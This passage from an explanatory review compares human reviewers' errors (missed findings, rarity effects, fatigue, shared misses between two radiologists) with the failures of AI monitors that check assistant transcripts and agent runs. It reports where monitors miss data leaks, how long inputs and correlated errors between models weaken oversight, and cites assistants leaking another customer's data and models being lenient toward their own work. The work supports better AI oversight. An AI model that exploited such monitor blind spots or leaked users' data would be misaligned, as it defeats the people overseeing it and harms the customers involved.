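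| Second abnormality | Finding one abnormality makes another harder to recognise | Perceptual | Llama-3.3-70B and four others: recall usually falls as files contain more flaws (2025) | Weak: the flaws changed along with their number | People: removing the first target helped with letters, but checklists failed. Models: judging one rule at a time was probably more accurate |
| Rare targets | Screeners miss a larger share of targets when they are rare | Mainly expectation | GPT-5.5 and three others: the models report lower risk when told that faults are rare (2026) | Weak: no test has used realistic rarity and counted misses | People: planted targets raised hits and often false alarms. Models: a threshold in software cut losses but rejected nearly everything |
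| Taxiway and runway | A crew sees the runway it expects | Expectation | 16 models, including Claude Sonnet 5: they often give the usual number of legs for an altered animal (2026) | Partial: poor counting also contributes | Models: a warning helped a little |
| Fire warning and fingerprint | Pilots and examiners accept a wrong answer they already have | Expectation | Eight models, including GPT 5.2: an earlier verdict changes how readily most of them report flaws (June 2026) | Close | People: training about automation bias reduced one kind of error. Models: blinding mostly undid the shift in caution |
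| N-rays | Physicists see the effect they predicted | Expectation | GPT-5 and others: too lenient towards their own work (March 2026). Eight other models: mostly test cases that fit their guess (April 2026) | Partial for self-review, close for testing guesses | People: hidden changes exposed the error. Models: a fresh context, and an instruction to try opposites |
| Ozone readings | Scientists blame the instrument for a real result | Expectation | Claude and GPT agents: they often keep the familiar answer after researchers reverse the data (October 2026) | Partial: the altered data deserved some doubt | People: repeated results changed more minds. Models: hiding the gene names |

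The closest matches between human and AI failures are errors of expectation, but this may partly reflect which experiments are easy to run. A researcher can give a model an expectation by adding one sentence to the prompt. It is much harder to make a model overlook part of its input without changing the input itself. The weak matches are therefore gaps in the evidence and do not show that models are immune.

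Some remedies have had similar results with people and models. General warnings did little to help students using an automated aid or models counting legs in altered pictures. Checklists did not reliably help radiologists or monitors with 57 rules. Naming the exact thing to look for worked much better, both for neuroradiologists reading brain scans and for monitors that had overlooked a blood type in an address field.

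### Similar behaviour, different causes

People see fine detail only near where they are looking, can keep only a few things in mind, and get tired. A model receives its whole input at once, can draw on any part of it while answering, and keeps nothing from one call to the next.

Shin acknowledges that the models in the AI version of the gorilla experiment do not have the limited attention that psychologists blame for inattentional blindness, and attributes their omissions to the way a prompt narrows what a model reports. Asking a model a different question may therefore be enough to correct an omission, whereas a radiologist who missed something may need to look at the scan again.

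The same remedy can also work for different reasons in people and in models. People searching for letters may miss fewer second targets when the first disappears because this frees working memory. A model has no such store to free, but fixing one flaw in a program before asking the model for another review might still help, perhaps because its report of that flaw would no longer influence what it writes next.

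A monitor is also easy to rerun with one thing changed, and an operator can sometimes rerun the system under review as well. Rerunning either one may reveal evidence that no single transcript contains. In the harder version of Xu's experiment, the assistant gave a customer either the right value or another customer's equally plausible value. Nothing in the exchange showed which it was, so even a perfect reviewer could only guess. All nine models scored about 50%, but this was not a failure of perception or expectation.

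Xu then changed the other customer's data and reran the request. If the answer changed, the assistant must have used that data. The table gives the monitors' average balanced accuracy.

| What the monitor received | No rule | Rule: block if the two answers differ |
|---|---|---|
| One run | 50.5% | 50.4% (told to imagine the second run) |
| Two real runs | 65.8% | 90.0% |

The monitors needed both the second run and the rule for comparing it with the first. Imagining the second run did not help, because the imagined answer matched the real one only 1.2% of the time.

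The comparison can still be too narrow. When monitors compared only the value the customer had asked for, they caught 99.7% of leaks in that value but only 1.4% of leaks elsewhere in the reply. When they compared everything, they caught 90.4% of the leaks elsewhere but flagged 75.7% of harmless sessions, because an assistant rarely words a reply the same way twice. The method was also less consistent at detecting whether an assistant merely agreed with the user. GPT-4o mini did very well on the leaks but scored 50% on this task.

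### Fatigue and long inputs

Fatigue shows most clearly how the causes differ, because models do not get tired. During the Second World War, radar operators detected fewer aircraft and submarines after 30 to 45 minutes on duty. *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* (Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2024) describes how the psychologist Norman Mackworth then studied the problem in a laboratory. Royal Air Force observers watched a clock hand for two hours and had to report when it jumped two positions instead of one. Their performance dropped after half an hour, and Mackworth recommended limiting such shifts to 30 minutes.

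Radiologists also seem to make more mistakes late in a long shift. *Fatigue in radiology*, a review, describes a study of ten trainees who worked shifts of more than ten hours. Their preliminary reports differed seriously from the final reports in 2% of cases in the last two hours and 1% earlier. A study of 2.9 million examinations also found more major discrepancies during longer shifts and towards the end of shifts. According to *Challenges of after-hours pediatric imaging*, radiologists' errors peak 10 to 12 hours into a shift. These studies did not control which cases came late, so harder cases may explain part of the increase.

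*Error and discrepancy in radiology* describes a more direct test, in which radiologists read 60 bone examinations at the beginning of a working day and again at the end. At the end of the day they had more trouble focusing their eyes and detected fewer fractures. Older studies of lung nodules had mixed results on whether detection falls during the day.

Over shorter periods, the decline may be small or absent in real work. Taylor-Phillips's team analysed the decisions of 360 specialists who read mammograms from more than a million women and chose when to take breaks. Over a session of up to 200 cases, the specialists continued to find about the same share of cancers, while the share of women they recalled for more tests fell from 4.66% to 3.24% and the average time per case fell from 74 to 55 seconds.

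Taylor-Phillips and colleagues think the specialists' criterion became stricter while their sensitivity stayed the same, much as in the prevalence effect. The data do not rule out a small loss, since the odds of detecting a cancer could have fallen by as much as a fifth over 200 cases. In a Norwegian study of 610,104 women, cancer detections fell by 5% and false alarms by 19% over the first 100 cases after a break.

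AI reviewers can also do worse as a task gets longer, but the decline depends on the length of the input. *Large Language Models for In-File Vulnerability Localization* (Sovrano, Bauer and Bacchelli, 2025) tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o, Llama 3 and two Mixtral models on 15 real security flaws, each moved to different places in files of 4,000 to 25,000 characters. In the longest files, the models tended to find flaws near the beginning and miss the same flaws near the end. When they named the wrong place, it was usually in the first 6,000 characters.

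Splitting files into smaller pieces raised recall by an average of more than 37% relative to whole files. But it also gave the models more chances to report something, and a smaller share of their reports were correct. Sovrano and colleagues chose the best of four sizes for each model and type of flaw using the same files on which they measured the gain, so the gain is probably somewhat overstated. Splitting still seems to have helped the models more than it helped the radiologists, who found no more nodules when they viewed chest films in six sections.

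Long inputs affect models differently. Xu made transcripts of 2 to 64 turns and gave the monitors two real runs and the rule for comparing them. As the transcripts grew, Mistral-24B and Qwen-2.5-72B lost up to 39 percentage points of accuracy, while the other five models stayed about the same or improved by up to 9 points. Average accuracy declined smoothly, but none of the seven models followed that pattern. The transcripts were artificial, so an operator would need to test a monitor on transcripts as long as the ones it will review.

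A monitor may do worse on longer runs because those runs are harder to judge. In *StepShield* (2026), an AI monitor's rate of early detection fell from 0.71 on agent runs of 3 to 8 steps to 0.47 on runs of 15 to 20 steps. The rate for a simple program with fixed rules fell proportionally more, from 0.34 to 0.18. Such a program cannot lose concentration, so the longer runs were probably harder to judge early. Irrelevant history may also have contributed. The AI monitor scored 0.59 when it saw the five preceding steps, 0.55 when it saw all of them and 0.52 when it saw only the current step.

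Longer inputs can also make a model more or less cautious. In *When Refusals Fail*, Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) gave agents harmful tasks followed by up to 200,000 tokens of random text. GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate rose from about 5% without the extra text to about 40% with the most text, while Grok 4 Fast's fell sharply from about 80%. Both models also became much worse at harmless tasks, so the changes in refusal may reflect confusion rather than caution. A monitor might react differently from these agents.

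These declines look like fatigue but have a different cause. A tired radiologist reads a scan less well because of earlier work, whereas a model reads a long file less well because of the file's length. If each file goes to the model in a separate call, the thousandth short file gets the same treatment as the first. Splitting long files might therefore help, but pausing between files would not.

A monitor that keeps all its cases in one conversation is more like a person on a long shift, because its input grows with every case. Even then, earlier cases affect it through text that is still in its input. The guards that copied their earlier decisions behaved differently when researchers edited the history. Starting a new conversation removes that history completely, while a break of 20 minutes or more only partly reset the mammogram readers' willingness to recall women.

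### Two reviewers who miss the same faults

Radiologists and AI monitors can both benefit from a second reviewer, but only if the second reviewer catches what the first one missed. Suppose each reviewer misses a share m of the faults, and r is the correlation between their errors, with 0 meaning that the errors are unrelated and 1 that they are identical. The share that both miss is:

missed by both = m² + r × m(1 − m)

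The term m² is the share of faults that both reviewers would miss if their errors were independent. The rest comes from their tendency to miss the same faults. If each reviewer misses 20% of faults, independent reviewers both miss 4%. With a correlation of 0.6 they both miss 13.6%, and with a correlation of 1 they both miss 20%, so the second reviewer catches nothing that the first missed.

Several studies have measured this correlation in AI models that judged the same items. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models how two sentences were related, for example whether the second contradicted the first. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had models choose the better of two responses. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 combinations of models and prompts to check labels for online shops.

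We can estimate the correlation for people from a study of 106,093 mammograms in the Netherlands (Duijm, Louwman and colleagues, 2009, *Inter-observer variability in mammography screening*). One radiologist found 63.9% of the cancers. Two would have found 68.8% if every woman whom either considered suspicious had gone for more tests. If both radiologists were equally good, the formula gives a correlation of about 0.79 between their misses.

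| Reviewers | Correlation of errors | Missed by both if each misses 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Strong models with small open models (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.07 | 5% |
| Five small open models, two prompts each (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.21 | 7% |
| Models from different families (*SynthAVE*) | 0.34 | 9% |
| Nine models from seven families (Kohli) | 0.39 | 10% |
| Models from the same family (*SynthAVE*) | 0.53 | 12% |
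| GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.56 | 13% |
| Two radiologists (estimated from Duijm and colleagues) | 0.79 | 17% |

The radiologists' correlation probably overstates how much their mistakes overlap. The second radiologist tried not to look at the first one's opinion but could have seen it. Some of the cancers were also diagnosed during the two years after screening, and a tumour that was not yet visible at screening counts as a miss for both radiologists. About 240 of the 770 cancers were missed by both radiologists. If 100 of these were not yet visible, the correlation would be about 0.71, and if 200 were, about 0.44.

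Kohli reaches the opposite conclusion, that people are roughly twice as independent as AI models. The measure is the number of independent votes that a panel is worth:

effective votes = n / [1 + (n − 1) × r]

Nine models with a correlation of 0.39 are equivalent to about 2.2 independent models. Kohli estimates 4.0 to 5.8 for people on the same kinds of item. But the comparison favours people, because the right answer was whatever most of 100 people chose. A mistake that most people shared would have counted as correct, while one that all the models shared would have counted as wrong. Nobody seems to have measured both correlations on one task where the right answer was established independently.

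Buying the second monitor from another company only partly solves the problem of shared errors. In *SynthAVE*, models from different families shared fewer errors, but Kohli found almost no difference, and the three most closely correlated pairs each combined models from different companies. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), which compared up to 349 models, found that more accurate models were more likely to agree when both were wrong. Strong models avoid many easy mistakes, so their remaining errors may concentrate on the same difficult items. When Hossain's team adjusted for how hard small models found each item, however, the correlation between strong models hardly changed on the team's main dataset, though small models may be a poor guide to what strong models find hard.

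A weak second reviewer can add more independent evidence than a strong one, but it may also raise many more false alarms. In Hossain's experiment, GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were wrong about 8% of the time, and the small models about 34% of the time. Suppose these figures applied to both missed faults and false alarms, and an alarm from either reviewer counted. Two strong models would both miss about 5% of the faults and together raise an alarm on 11% of the sound items. A strong model and a small one would both miss about 4% of the faults, but together raise an alarm on 38% of the sound items.

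Majority voting does not solve the problem either. On one of Hossain's datasets, the three strongest models together were right 93.3% of the time, compared with 91.5% for a mixed panel of 11. On a second dataset, about safe responses, the mixed panel did better, at 71.3% compared with 68.0%. In Kohli's experiment, the best single model did about as well as the whole panel on one set of items and better on the other three, but an operator would need known answers to identify that model.

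Agreement between monitors is also weaker evidence than it appears. Kohli's nine models all agreed on 319 of 1,000 items and were wrong on 9.1% of those. If their errors had been independent, the figure would have been about 0.02%. *Collective Intelligence Meets Medical Decision-Making* suggests having two radiologists read each mammogram independently and consulting others only when the two disagree. This would save time, but it cannot catch cancers that both radiologists miss. Two AI monitors used this way would also fail to catch errors that both miss.

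Xu accidentally found an error that two leading AI models shared. Both models checked 40 test items that were supposed to contain no clue about which of two values was leaked, and both approved all 40. But in 25 of the 28 items where the values could be ranked, the leaked value was the larger or later one. A simple statistical test revealed the pattern because it counted values, whereas both models had judged whether the items looked plausible. Three of Xu's original findings no longer held after the correction.

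A human reviewer can provide a different kind of check, which a second model may not, but only if the reviewer forms an independent opinion. Shin cites a study in which doctors who received wrong advice about chest X-rays did about 40% worse than those who received correct advice, whether the advice supposedly came from an AI or a colleague.

### Whether human comparisons mislead

Words such as "blindness" and "fatigue" describe behaviour but also suggest a cause. If the cause is different in a model, these words can lead people to the wrong remedy. Someone who thought a monitor was tired might give it fewer files per day, which would not help.

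Comparisons with people can also mislead operators about which tasks are easy for a model. Anyone who could review a complicated program would probably notice a blood type in an address field, yet capable models approved it. An operator who judged a monitor by its performance on hard cases, as one might judge a person, could miss this weakness.

An experiment designed for people can work on a model even if the explanation for the human error does not carry over. Berbaum's comparison of the same film with and without a nodule shows whether one finding affects another, whether the reviewer is a person or a model. Wood's secret removal of the prism works just as well with data files, and Zhang and Li's reversal of gene data follows much the same logic. Psychologists had to develop such controls because they could not observe radiologists' thinking directly or rely on radiologists' own accounts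 of it. People who test AI monitors have similar difficulties.

An experiment borrowed from research on people can even produce evidence against applying the human explanation to a model. Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, mentioned the danger more often when Shin gave it more questions about the nodule. Shin also argues that the resemblance to the gorilla study is informative because the mechanisms probably differ. The resemblance suggests that narrow tasks may be risky for very different kinds of reviewer.

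This reply justifies borrowing tests, but not borrowing explanations or assuming that the same remedies will work. A list of human errors will also omit errors that only models make and problems that depend on how computer systems work. For example, Xu's test for leaks that no single transcript can reveal came from computer security, where researchers already knew that some violations show up only when two runs are compared.
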